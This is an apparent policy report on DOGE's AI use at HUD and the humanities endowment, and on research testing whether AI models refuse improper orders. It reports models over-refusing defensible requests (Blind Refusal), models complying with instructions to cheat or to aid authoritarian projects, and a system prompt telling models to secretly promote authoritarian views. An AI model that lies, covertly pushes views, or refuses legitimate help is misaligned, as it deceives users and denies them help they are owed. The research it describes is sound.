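In the summer of 2025 DOGE presented SweetREX, a tool meant to find regulations to repeal and draft the documents that repeal them, to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The tool is named after Christopher Sweet, a DOGE associate. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes the slides and instructions, which Democracy Forward obtained through public records requests.

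The AI first marks whether a statute requires each section of the regulations and recommends keeping the section or deleting all or part of it. Policy staff accept or reject the recommendations in a spreadsheet. The software then drafts two versions of the repeal, one that invites public comment first and a faster one meant for uncontroversial changes. Lawyers edit the drafts. If the public submits comments, the software groups them by argument, staff choose the arguments that matter, and they receive a final rule by email within minutes.

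According to the slides, agency staff "make all the decisions", but the form makes some decisions easier than others. The reviewers' guide in HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) states that "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case". A reviewer who agrees to a deletion need only select "agree". To keep a section that the AI has marked for deletion, a reviewer should write three or four sentences on why it is essential. Deleting a section that the AI would keep requires only about one sentence.

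SweetREX's criteria also include policy judgements, such as whether a rule's costs to private parties appear to outweigh its public benefits and whether it unduly burdens small businesses. A president is entitled to want fewer rules. Sherk, who complained that a Labor Department unit was slow to draft a rule, would see much to like in the software, because an appointee could use it to get a draft the same afternoon. Officials would then be unable to stall a repeal by drafting slowly, whether the repeal was lawful or unlawful.

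HUD also had fewer lawyers to object to the deletions. Its legal office had reportedly lost 39 percent of its staff by June 2025, according to Revolving Door Project's *DOGE* (2026). The remaining staff were supposed to review the spreadsheet and edit the drafts. When deletion is the default, lawyers who are short of time will tend to let deletions through.

No one outside the government has established whether SweetREX led to the repeal of any rule. A person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that they do not show whether HUD rescinded any rule on the tool's recommendation. HUD's list of its AI uses omits SweetREX, and the department did not answer questions about it. DOGE's promise to cut rulemaking time by at least 90 percent also looks doubtful. A former Labor Department employee called DOGE's estimate of how fast people review public comments "wildly incorrect", since that work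 often took weeks.

*DOGE Used AI for Housing Policy. The Government Won't Say How* (Elliott, 2026) reports that HUD has withheld other records about DOGE's AI, in part by citing a legal privilege that does not exist. The released slides advertise more than 8,000 words of prompts, but HUD withheld the contents of a slide titled "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance" under an exemption for internal deliberations. Outsiders can therefore check Lavingia's instructions line by line but not the prompts behind SweetREX, which an inspector looking for an unlawful instruction would need most.

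### Replacing whole jobs

In April 2025 Anthony Jancso, who had earlier helped to staff DOGE, was recruiting for a project to put AI agents into federal agencies. He told an online group of former employees of Palantir, a data-analysis company, that his team had found more than 300 roles with almost fully standardised procedures. He wrote that automating them would free "at least 70k" full-time employees for more valuable work within a year. Several readers responded with clown emojis.

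Haskins and Elliott, in *A DOGE Recruiter Is Staffing a Project to Deploy AI Agents*, found it unclear whom the new recruits would work for. A federal employee who knew government contracting told them that procedures differ too much between agencies for one system to spread easily. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, said agents could not do the work of 70,000 people "unless you're using funny math". He was judging the agents of early 2025, and agents have improved greatly since. That progress does less to weaken the objection about procedures, because a more capable model does not make two agencies' rules alike.

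The VA had a plan closer to this reference's disability example. It receives more than two million disability claims a year and took an average of 130 days to decide one. In March 2025 a senior official told DOGE that a small pilot had cut the decision time for 3 percent of recent claims to under 30 days, according to ProPublica. The official wanted to raise that share to 30 percent and eventually use AI and other automation to decide all but the most complex claims within a few days. DOGE also proposed consolidating the claims department and relying more on AI. Faster decisions would clearly help veterans who have waited four months, but this is also work in which an examiner might notice that the wrong people were losing benefits.

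| Tool | Effect on people who could refuse | What is known about its use |
|---|---|---|
| GSAi chatbot | Only assisted them | About 1,500 users in March 2025 |
| AutoRIF, later the Workforce Reshaping Tool | Only assisted them; contains no AI | OPM offers it to agencies |
| Llama model for resignation emails | Only assisted them | Reported as used |
| AI review of weekly reports | Would have watched staff and supplied judgements about them | Reported as a plan |
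| Scanning of messages at the Environmental Protection Agency | Would have watched staff | Reported by unnamed sources |
| VA contract tool | Supplied judgements that staff had not made | Used; more than 2,000 contracts flagged |
| SweetREX | Would have supplied judgements that staff had not made | Presented to HUD; no confirmed repeal |
| AI agents for 70,000 posts | Would have replaced them | A recruiter's claim |

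The only entry that would have replaced large numbers of officials is also the one with the weakest evidence behind it.

### Did AI cause the staff cuts?

The federal civilian workforce shrank by nearly 256,000 people, or 11.3 percent, in 2025, according to a government watchdog's count cited in Rowland (2026), *Federal workforce shrank by 256,000 in 2025. Deficit barely moved*. According to Rogelberg, 386,826 people left and about 122,000 joined in the year to January 2026, a net loss of about 264,000. Most of those who left resigned or retired, and only about 17,000, or 4 percent, were formally laid off. The decline has since reached roughly 340,000 jobs, according to Just The News' *Federal workforce down 340,000 under Trump, nearing Clinton-era record, jobs data show*.

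AI explains little of this. The resignation offer went out in January 2025, before DOGE had released GSAi or sent Lavingia to the VA, and it required only an email and a promise of pay. The layoff software didn't use AI. HUD's lawyers had left before anyone reported that SweetREX existed.

What happened to the work afterwards supports the same conclusion. An IRS employee told Rogelberg that the agency was short-staffed and expected its roughest tax season since the pandemic. Agencies replaced 20,600 of the people who had taken the resignation offers, according to *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs* (Newhouse, 2026). OPM disputed the findings and said agencies had left about 85 percent of those jobs unfilled. An unfilled job does not prove that AI is doing the work, since the agency may have dropped the work or given it to remaining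 staff. In March 2026 OPM also began a campaign to recruit young workers. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said the government still lacked people who understood modern AI.

Officials may have been more willing to cut jobs because they expected AI to take over the work. Thomas Shedd, who then ran technology at the GSA, told its staff that AI would be a key part of cutting costs, according to Tech Policy Press. His statement is consistent with Salvaggio's argument that AI need only look like a plausible substitute. Nobody can measure how many jobs were cut for that reason, and the administration had other reasons to cut.

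So far, the departures have done more than AI to reduce the number of officials who could refuse an unlawful order. They may also have changed who is left. Kettl (2026), in *The number of federal employees is down*, argues that the government has lost experts faster than employees overall, and an official needs expertise to recognise that an order breaks an obscure statute. A resignation offer may appeal most to people who dislike the new leadership, though it also appeals to those close to retirement.

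AI could still make the loss permanent. A later government that wanted to rebuild HUD's legal office would have to pay for lawyers even though the software already appeared to do their drafting. Peterson's model describes this kind of inheritance from one government to the next.

The public may also find it harder to follow federal workforce data. Heckman (2026) reported on December 1, 2026, in *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information*, that OPM had taken down two workforce dashboards. A spokesperson called the removal a precaution while the agency reviewed the data and how accessible they were.

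### Federal AI by late 2026

Agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses. For 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses, up 69 percent in a year, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Some of the growth probably reflects clearer reporting rules. Of the uses with a stated stage of development, nearly 60 percent were pilots or had not yet reached the pilot stage.

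The total is a poor guide to how automation affects refusal, because one entry might be a tool for summarising meetings and another might screen a million claims. The 445 uses that agencies classed as "high-impact", about one in eight, are more relevant. Their output is the principal basis for a decision with serious consequences, so a person who disagrees with it faces the greatest obstacles. More than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about safeguards, such as testing, monitoring or ways to appeal.

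Even that count may be too low. The Biden administration had also asked for details of systems that "significantly influence" an outcome, but the Trump administration narrowed the test to systems whose output is the principal basis for the outcome. Agencies then removed 32 uses from the high-risk group, including nine in Justice Department law enforcement. A system could fall outside the group even if an examiner almost always follows its advice, because the examiner might still count as the one deciding. The inventories are the main public record, but they also leave out the AI tools that DOGE deployed, which caused the most controversy.

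Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argues that DOGE may have slowed the government's adoption of AI. About a quarter of the government's AI job listings since 2016 dated from 2024 or later, and many of the people hired through those listings were still on probation when the firings began, which made them easy to dismiss. DOGE also closed or disrupted the government's own technology teams. Courts found that its staff had obtained private data without showing a legitimate need, which made agencies warier of sharing data.

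Because DOGE presented AI as a way to cut jobs, employees who might have welcomed it saw it as a threat. Brookings suggests that some may have stalled or quietly blocked pilots. If so, they were delaying a technology that might one day make such delays ineffective. They could not have claimed to be resisting an unlawful order, since adopting software is lawful, and some of what they held up may have been useful to the public.

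The 69 percent rise in reported uses does not necessarily contradict Brookings, because an agency can add pilots to a list without changing how it works. Nobody knows what adoption would have looked like without DOGE. Brookings's argument about the loss of technical staff is stronger, because it also finds that contractors worked on 72 percent of the deployed systems for which agencies reported an origin. An agency without its own engineers has fewer people who can read a contractor's prompt and object to it.

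In November 2025 Kupor said that DOGE "doesn't exist" as a centralised body, though he added that its principles survived (Fortune, 2025). Its temporary organisation expired on July 4, 2026, and claimed to have saved $215 billion, according to Mion's *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (2026). Musk's initial target had been $2 trillion. Two months before it expired, a judge blocked DOGE's cancellation of humanities grants, which staff had selected for cancellation partly with ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026).

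A full account of what DOGE automated may never appear. E&E News reported that the White House budget director told Congress he planned no closing report. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO) tried to establish who had worked for DOGE, ten agencies provided the information late or not at all. The U.S. DOGE Service, the permanent office that housed the team, did not expire when the team did, and GAO notes that its work could continue.

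Abu Dhabi, the largest of the United Arab Emirates, has set a more ambitious goal. Its Government Digital Strategy for 2025 to 2027 includes 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) in funding, more than 200 AI systems and a plan to automate all government processes by 2027. These are targets, and they do not show how much an AI system may decide without an official. Officials who refuse orders there also have fewer institutions to support them, because Abu Dhabi's ruler faces no election and no elected legislature that could stop him.

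## What does the cancellation of humanities grants with ChatGPT show?

The VA's engineer published his code, but outsiders could not see how reviewers used its results. A lawsuit over humanities grants revealed how people used an AI's results in another DOGE project. In April 2025 DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded for research, archives, museums and films. A DOGE member had used ChatGPT to look for links between the grants and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Scholarly associations and grant holders sued, obtained the spreadsheets and emails, and questioned the people involved under oath. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) used that evidence to reconstruct what happened.

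### Two reviews of the same grants

Normally, outside experts review an NEH grant application, staff make a recommendation, and a council of private citizens advises the chairman, who decides. The agency almost never cancelled a grant after awarding it. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of cancellations, and in those cases the recipient had broken the terms.

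In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end DEI grants as far as the law allowed. NEH staff rated each grant awarded since President Biden took office as high, medium, low or not applicable, based on how closely it seemed to involve DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology". Michael McDonald, then the acting chairman, testified that the aim was to find grants the agency might cancel. McMahon doesn't mention anyone refusing to do the rating.

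Two DOGE members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders on March 12. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or handled grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years with about $322 million still to be paid.

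The next day Wolfson sent the two men the staff's ratings. Fox used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated not applicable. His spreadsheet contains 1,162 short project descriptions. With each one he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told the model to begin with yes or no and then explain, all in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

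One of the grants paid for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building codes and waste rules. ChatGPT's answer was yes, with the reason that the industry had influenced municipal officials and the tag "#DEI". The answer was also yes for a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses, on the grounds that they would improve understanding of Jewish thought. A third grant was for digitising a medical history library's flap books, whose pages have parts that readers can lift. ChatGPT's answer was that this promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts". When lawyers showed McDonald that answer, he said that it mischaracterised the grant. McMahon does not give the staff's rating for each project, but she describes the ChatGPT review as covering grants that staff had rated not applicable.

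Two other projects come close to the kind of matched pair that an inspector might use to test a system for bias. ChatGPT answered yes for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, because it would recognise their contributions. It answered no for a programme in which veterans and other West Texans would read books about war, explaining that the programme "focuses on veterans". The projects differed in other ways, but the explanations suggest that ethnicity accounts for the different answers.

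McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had guessed what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to please him. She cites no test of this, and the wording of the question may be enough to explain the answers. The question was whether a project related "at all" to diversity, and almost any project about history or culture does. A programme officer given the same question would probably have asked what it meant.

### The acting chairman objects

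Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into the lists he gave McDonald, in a column headed "DEI Rationale", without telling him where they came from. McDonald later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel.

On March 31 Fox told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would carry out its plans that week, and that he would prefer McDonald to "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later admitted that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. He testified that DOGE generally moved fast "to avoid Government employees dragging their feet on cancellations". He was trying to prevent staff from refusing by stalling, though NEH staff had given him little reason to expect this. They had handed over their ratings the day after they met him, and his complaint was that the work had taken two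 or three weeks.

In an April 1 email, McDonald objected that there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding" where the stated rationale showed that a project had no DEI component. He also conceded that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox both rejected the recommendation.

Fox then sent the cancellation notices himself, from an email account outside the agency. DOGE had typed McDonald's name at the bottom. On April 3 Fox reported that he had delivered 1,208 of the 1,220 notices meant for organisations. The version that McMahon reproduces refers to the president's agenda but doesn't mention DEI or AI, so recipients could not have learned from it how DOGE chose their grants. NEH's chief information officer, who had helped compile the staff ratings, told one grant holder that he and his colleagues had not realised it was happening.

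McDonald's opposition was half-hearted. He testified that he understood the goal to be "a clean slate", he let DOGE use his name, and he later maintained that he had been the final decision-maker. McMahon did not believe him, partly because he could not explain why some grants had survived. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) goes further, calling the agency's leaders "bystanders". That description fits the officials who learned of the cancellations afterwards better than it fits McDonald, whose staff had drawn up the first list.

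When Mark Sandy questioned the hold on aid to Ukraine in 2019, the White House had to transfer his signing authority to someone else. At the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), McDonald formally kept the authority to cancel grants, but DOGE used it without him.

### The ruling of May 2026

On May 7, 2026, McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. DOGE had no authority from Congress to cancel NEH grants, and the president's orders gave it only an advisory role. The cancellations violated the First Amendment because DOGE had chosen which grants to cancel based on the views they seemed to express and their association with the Biden administration. They also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics as reasons to cancel.

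The government argued that ChatGPT, not an official, had sorted the grants by viewpoint. Judge McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, which made the classifications "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". The government also could not point to a single grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. A leader might still persuade voters that an AI was to blame for a bad decision.

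The government also argued that a newly elected administration may reconsider what it pays for. McMahon agreed that it may set new priorities for future grants, within the law. But Congress instructed NEH by statute to support work on the cultures of minority and tribal communities, among others, and to give particular regard to scholars and institutions from traditionally underrepresented groups. DOGE treated those subjects as grounds for cancellation. The democratic objection to bureaucratic resistance therefore fails in this case, because an official who tried to save such a grant was defending an instruction from Congress.

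The judge ordered the government to withdraw the notices, inform every affected recipient, and never again cancel these grants on the same or similar grounds, but she did not order it to pay. The government appealed on July 6. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, the government must still comply during the appeal, and recipients had until July 13 to file reinstatement paperwork. Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that the agency has begun restoring grants.

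The appeal may be decided on which court should have heard the case. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that some disputes over cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government. McMahon held that those orders do not cover constitutional claims like these. A higher court could reverse her on that point without disagreeing with anything she wrote about ChatGPT.

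### How much did ChatGPT matter?

DOGE could have cancelled most of the grants without any AI. Its cancellation lists had about 1,477 grants, and McMahon counts 1,057 that DOGE marked as related to DEI. She does not say how many of those got the label from ChatGPT alone, since the final lists also drew on the staff's ratings. The remaining 420 or so, more than a quarter, had no DEI label, and DOGE cancelled them because they were awarded in the Biden years. Only about 40 grants from those years survived, so DOGE could have cancelled nearly the same grants using just the list of Biden-era grants that Cavanaugh sent on the first day.

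Fox's keyword search would also have found many of the projects that ChatGPT flagged, without any need to understand the words. His terms included "immigrants", "indigenous" and "diversity". It is also not clear that ChatGPT changed his mind about the grants he cared most about. ChatGPT had flagged a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour. Fox defended that label under oath and called the film "inherently related to DEI".

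ChatGPT mainly supplied reasons for cancelling projects that a keyword search would probably have missed, such as one on the history of plastics. These reasons also made the list look as if someone had considered each grant individually. McDonald could tell that some of the reasons were unsound, but he had to argue against them without knowing that a chatbot had written them.

ChatGPT did not save much labour. If a programme officer needed five minutes to read a description and write one line about it, 1,162 descriptions would take about 97 hours, or a day and a half for eight officers. But DOGE would have had to ask the officers, who had already given their answer. Any of them could have asked for a definition, taken a week to reply, or warned a grant holder. Fox's question to ChatGPT did not mention cancellation or indicate that a yes could end somebody's funding.

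The cancellations modestly support the prediction that AI will let leaders carry out unlawful orders with fewer people. Cancelling grants takes few people even without AI, since a list and an email account are enough. AI replaced the officials' judgement about which grants related to DEI, and its answers did not need to be good to serve that purpose.

DOGE's taking the decision away from the agency mattered more than the use of ChatGPT. If McDonald had kept the decision, he could have struck out the ChatGPT rationales he found absurd. Without it, he would have lost the argument on April 1 even if Fox had written every rationale by hand.

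The cancellations would still have been unlawful if DOGE had used a better model. ChatGPT flagged the Boston Symphony Orchestra's project to preserve old concert recordings because sharing cultural heritage "promotes diversity, equity, and inclusion", and a better model might not have done so. But a better model would also have found projects about Black history more reliably, and McMahon held that DOGE had no right to cancel projects for being about Black history. She wrote that it did not matter whether the labels were coherent, because DOGE had set out to eliminate ideas it disliked.

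The staff's cooperation also makes it harder to describe the case as software replacing officials who resisted. Nobody at NEH is known to have resisted before DOGE arrived, and McMahon counted the staff's own ratings as part of the unconstitutional process. The staff may have had good reason to think the task lawful, since an official can rate a grant without cancelling it, and the president's orders told agencies to stay within the law. In doing their jobs, they also rated many grants not applicable, which kept the first list shorter than DOGE wanted, and DOGE used ChatGPT to get around that result.

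### The evidence DOGE left behind

Fox's spreadsheet preserved the project descriptions alongside ChatGPT's answers. This record mattered most to the equal protection claim, which depended on showing that DOGE had sorted grants by characteristics such as race and sex. In hundreds of cases, according to McMahon, the written rationale shows that a project was labeled only because of its connection with a particular race, sex or other protected trait. ChatGPT had flagged a film about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, because the event affected Black civil rights. When questioned about the film, Fox agreed with the label and said, "It's focused on a singular race."

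Such evidence can easily disappear. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald also used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some of their Signal messages were gone by the time of the lawsuit. The plaintiffs asked McMahon to penalise the government for the loss. She declined, partly because they had won without the messages and the surviving record was "damning enough".

Much of the surviving evidence came out only after a court order. The government first presented 27 documents to the court as the complete record of the decision. None of them mentioned keyword searches, ChatGPT or DOGE's part in choosing the grants. In December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to produce the rest and allowed the plaintiffs to seek further evidence, and about 3,700 more documents followed. In March 2026 she also let the plaintiffs repost videos of the DOGE members' testimony, according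 to Law360's *The Authors Guild et al v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026).

The new material changed the result on one of the three grounds. In July 2025, before seeing it, McMahon found that the plaintiffs were not yet likely to prove that DOGE had acted without authority. They later proved it, largely with ordinary emails and testimony. McDonald's April 1 message had not saved the grants he wanted to keep, but it became some of the strongest evidence that DOGE had made the decision instead of him.

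The July ruling, issued less than four months after the cancellations, also stopped the government from giving the money to anyone else. But McMahon did not order payment, because she believed only the Court of Federal Claims could do so, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The final ruling came 13 months after the cancellation notices. In their complaint, several recipients said they had arranged their working lives around the grants. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who was writing a book about a 1962 temple theft, said NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her university. Lee Jasperse had won a fellowship at a historical society that depended on $30,000 from NEH, and lost it when the money was withdrawn.

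## Do AI models refuse improper orders?

ChatGPT answered the DOGE member's questions about humanities grants, but he never told it that answering yes could lead to somebody losing their funding, so the episode can't show whether a model would refuse an order it could recognise as improper. Researchers have tested this more directly by comparing models with people, asking models to help with censorship and surveillance, and giving AI agents office tasks that could be done lawfully or unlawfully. By mid-2026 the best models refused most requests that were openly authoritarian, but models did less well when they had to work out the harmful purpose. None of these tests gave a model an unlawful order inside a real government agency.

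### Models and people given the same instructions

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with people in a die-roll game. A player watches a die roll in private and reports the number, earning one cent for a one and up to six cents for a six. A player who reports a six every time, whatever the roll, earns 60 cents over ten rolls. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions telling someone else how to report the rolls. They then gave the instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The 975 people could earn a bonus by following the instructions.

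In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, almost all the agents, human and machine, followed instructions to report honestly. When told to cheat as much as possible, 42 percent of the human agents complied, compared with 93 percent for GPT-4. In a second game, players earned money and had to declare it for a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents followed 26 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, and GPT-4 followed 61 percent.

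Köbis and colleagues also swapped the instructions, giving people the ones meant for machines and machines the ones meant for people. The gap remained, so the wording of the instructions did not explain it. Three other models behaved much like GPT-4 in the die game. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 percent of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79 percent.

These results support the prediction that AI will carry out orders that some people would refuse, but they are a poor guide to what would happen in a government office in late 2026. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other models from 2024. The stakes were a few cents, and cheating in a game is not a crime. The human agents were strangers who risked a small bonus, whereas an official who refuses may lose a salary. A strikingly large number of people agreed to cheat for so little money, which fits the record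 of officials who went along with abuses.

People in the experiments were also less honest when they delegated the reporting to a machine. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves. That fell to about 75 percent when they had to write explicit rules telling a machine what to report for each roll. It fell to about 15 percent when they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them get the machine to lie without explicitly telling it to.

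The head of a disability agency could similarly give an AI system a savings target without telling it to reject valid claims. Human examiners given the same target might ask how to meet it. But the dial made more difference than the use of a machine did. When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked humans to in the die game, and only slightly more often in the tax game.

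### Openly authoritarian requests

Researchers later tested newer models with requests for help with more serious abuses. In *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026), the political economist Hall tested five leading models on 138 scenarios inspired by the methods of past authoritarian governments. The scenarios included building a surveillance system, spreading disinformation and using customer data to find a company's critics. Other AI models graded each response from 1 to 5, and Hall counted a 4 or 5 as resistance.

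Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80 percent. GPT-5.4, for example, refused to design a facial recognition system to identify protest organisers. Grok helped plan a court reform that would end judges' independence while appearing to modernise the courts.

An authoritarian request is not necessarily an unlawful order. Some legislatures could pass that court reform legally, and a company's request for help finding its critics is not a government order. Hall also used the models without a system prompt, so the results show how they answer an anonymous member of the public.

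By July, Hall's public leaderboard covered 20 models and used 103 unreleased scenarios. Its scores combine results on direct requests with results on harder scenarios in which the harmful purpose is less obvious. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* recorded the scores on July 20.

| Model | Developer | Share of scenarios resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 91.3% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 90.3% |
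| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 85.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 53.4% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Alibaba | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 11.7% |

Developers have released stronger models since then, but the range of scores shows that whether AI refuses improper orders depends on the model. A government that wants compliance can choose a more compliant one. In a further experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people who could choose an agent based on its past die-roll reports preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

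Some models may have scored well partly because they were trained on the test. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reported that Anthropic had begun using it to train and evaluate its models, starting with Claude Opus 4.8. Hall welcomed this but wants new, secret scenarios, because a model may do well on a familiar kind of question and still miss an unfamiliar abuse. He also thinks that a powerful official, or the head of an AI company, will always be able to get around a model's limits. If he is right, even a model with a perfect score might not stop a determined president.

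### Requests for power

Leaders who want more power seldom describe their plans as authoritarian. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on 576 requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. None mentioned illegal or harmful means.

The models refused 3.1 percent of requests in which the writer would gain power and nobody would lose any. They refused 14.5 percent when someone else would lose power and the writer would gain nothing, and 23.6 percent when the writer would take power from someone else. For requests of this last kind, refusals rose from 13.8 percent when the loser was one person to 41.3 percent when it was a whole society.

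The models therefore gave at least some help with most requests to take power from a society. The requests involved no unlawful means, so helping may often have been the right response. A party that wins an election, for example, also takes power from others. PowerBench is better evidence that models notice who stands to lose than that they can recognise an unlawful order. A model's willingness to help also depended on the language of the request, and different models were stricter in different languages, so a test in English may not predict how the same model treats officials who use another language.

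In another version of the test, the writer claimed to be an AI agent, and the odds of refusal roughly doubled for all three kinds of power request. But the agent was asking for power for itself. In an automated agency, one system would more often pass a person's order to another system, and this experiment does not show whether the second system would refuse it.

Martorell and colleagues also sent each request as a single message and turned off the models' reasoning, the text that many models write to work through a problem before they answer. When they turned reasoning on for eight of the models, refusals fell on average. An agency would probably leave reasoning on for difficult work, so it might see fewer refusals than PowerBench found.

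The evidence is mixed on whether models give more weight to an order from a president than to the same request from a stranger. In PowerBench, models were somewhat more likely to refuse people who already held a lot of power. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) found that models complied slightly more with superiors. Models acted out conversations between people such as a police captain and a lieutenant, in which one asked the other for something unsafe. GPT-5 complied with 7.4 percent of requests from superiors and 5.2 percent of requests from subordinates. Five other models, most of them small or fairly old, showed similar differences. The unsafe requests came from a general list that includes asking for a dirty joke, so the results are weak evidence about orders to break the law. In PowerBench, the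 choice of model mattered more than how much power the requester held, since average refusal of power requests ranged from about 1 percent to 35 percent across the 24 models.

### When the deployer writes the instructions

A government that deploys a model can write the model's system prompt, and models generally give those instructions priority over what a user types. Hall left the system prompt empty, and PowerBench's main tests used a single neutral sentence as the prompt. Neither study's results show what happens when the deployer wants the model to behave badly.

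Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, measured authoritarian attitudes in 17 models. They used questionnaires that psychologists had developed for people, made-up situations in which the model chose what to do, and 1,000 realistic writing tasks on political subjects. Without special instructions, the models often agreed with authoritarian statements in the questionnaires but rarely expressed such views in the writing tasks.

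The researchers then added a system prompt that told each model to secretly promote authoritarian views. Fifteen of the 17 models became more authoritarian, and the effect on the realistic writing tasks was very large. The exceptions were Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused outright, and YandexGPT 5, a Russian model whose answers hardly changed, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

AuAu measures the opinions in a model's text, not its obedience to orders. A model that writes a one-sided essay on request might still refuse an order to stop somebody's benefits. Most of the 17 models were small or cheaper versions, and four were the same small model at different stages of training. But the experiment shows that a model's ordinary behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave when a deployer instructs it to act differently. The two exceptions suggest that developers can make a model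 resist such instructions.

A deployer can also use instructions to make a model more careful. Köbis and colleagues tried three warnings in the die game. One reminded the model that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, another that misreporting the die is dishonest, and the third prohibited misreporting under any circumstances. The warnings reduced cheating overall but usually did not eliminate it. The prohibition worked best, especially when the researchers added it to the end of the user's message rather than to the system prompt.

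An agency that wants its AI to obey the law could easily write a general instruction to act lawfully, but in these experiments general principles worked less well than a ban on the exact form of cheating. The agency would therefore have to foresee each abuse and prohibit it specifically. However, the models were old, and newer ones may respond better to general instructions.

### Refusal can protect a bad rule

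A model that often refuses requests is not necessarily a check on power. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used an AI model to write 1,290 requests from people who wanted help getting around a rule. The rule was fair in some requests, but in most it was plainly unjust or absurd, had been applied unfairly, came from someone with no right to impose it, or deserved an exception. One request came from a journalist facing authoritarian censorship.

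The researchers tested 18 model versions from seven families. The models declined 75.4 percent of the requests where breaking the rule was defensible, and about 96 percent of those where the rule was fair. Even excluding requests that called for dangerous knowledge, which might justify a refusal, the models declined 59.6 percent of the requests about bad rules. In more than half of all their refusals in the bad-rule cases, the models discussed what might be wrong with the rule before declining.

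Suppose the president unlawfully orders an examiner to cut off certain claimants, and she asks the agency's AI how to keep paying them. A model that treats every rule as binding would refuse to help her, which would protect the president's order. If the agency's leadership can also issue new rules to staff, such a model could make resistance harder without carrying out an unlawful order itself.

However, *Blind Refusal* covers only a narrow kind of resistance. Pattison and colleagues deliberately left out requests to draft a complaint or find a lawyer, and counted a response as a refusal if it suggested such routes without helping with the evasion. An examiner who doubts an order is often better off going to an inspector general than secretly working around it. The requests covered landlords, employers, schools and clubs as well as governments. They included only injustices that a moderate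 observer would recognise at once, so they don't test how models respond to orders whose legality is uncertain.

Together with the other tests, the results suggest that refusal rates partly measure general caution. GPT-5.4 resisted all of Hall's direct requests, but the versions of it in *Blind Refusal* helped with at most about 11 percent of the requests about bad rules. Grok 4 complied with half of Hall's direct requests. It helped with 58 percent of the requests about bad rules, but also with a third of those about fair ones. In PowerBench, too, models that refused many power requests tended to refuse many requests that affected nobody's power. Claude and Gemini were best at distinguishing good rules from bad, but no model reliably helped with the bad rules while refusing to help with the fair ones.

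Too much caution would also hinder lawful government. Hall points out that a request to improve "citizen engagement scoring" could come from an ordinary public service or from a system for punishing dissent, and the model may have no way to tell which. If models refused everything that could be misused, private companies would be deciding which policies an elected government could carry out. Critics such as James Sherk make a similar objection to career officials who block lawful policies.

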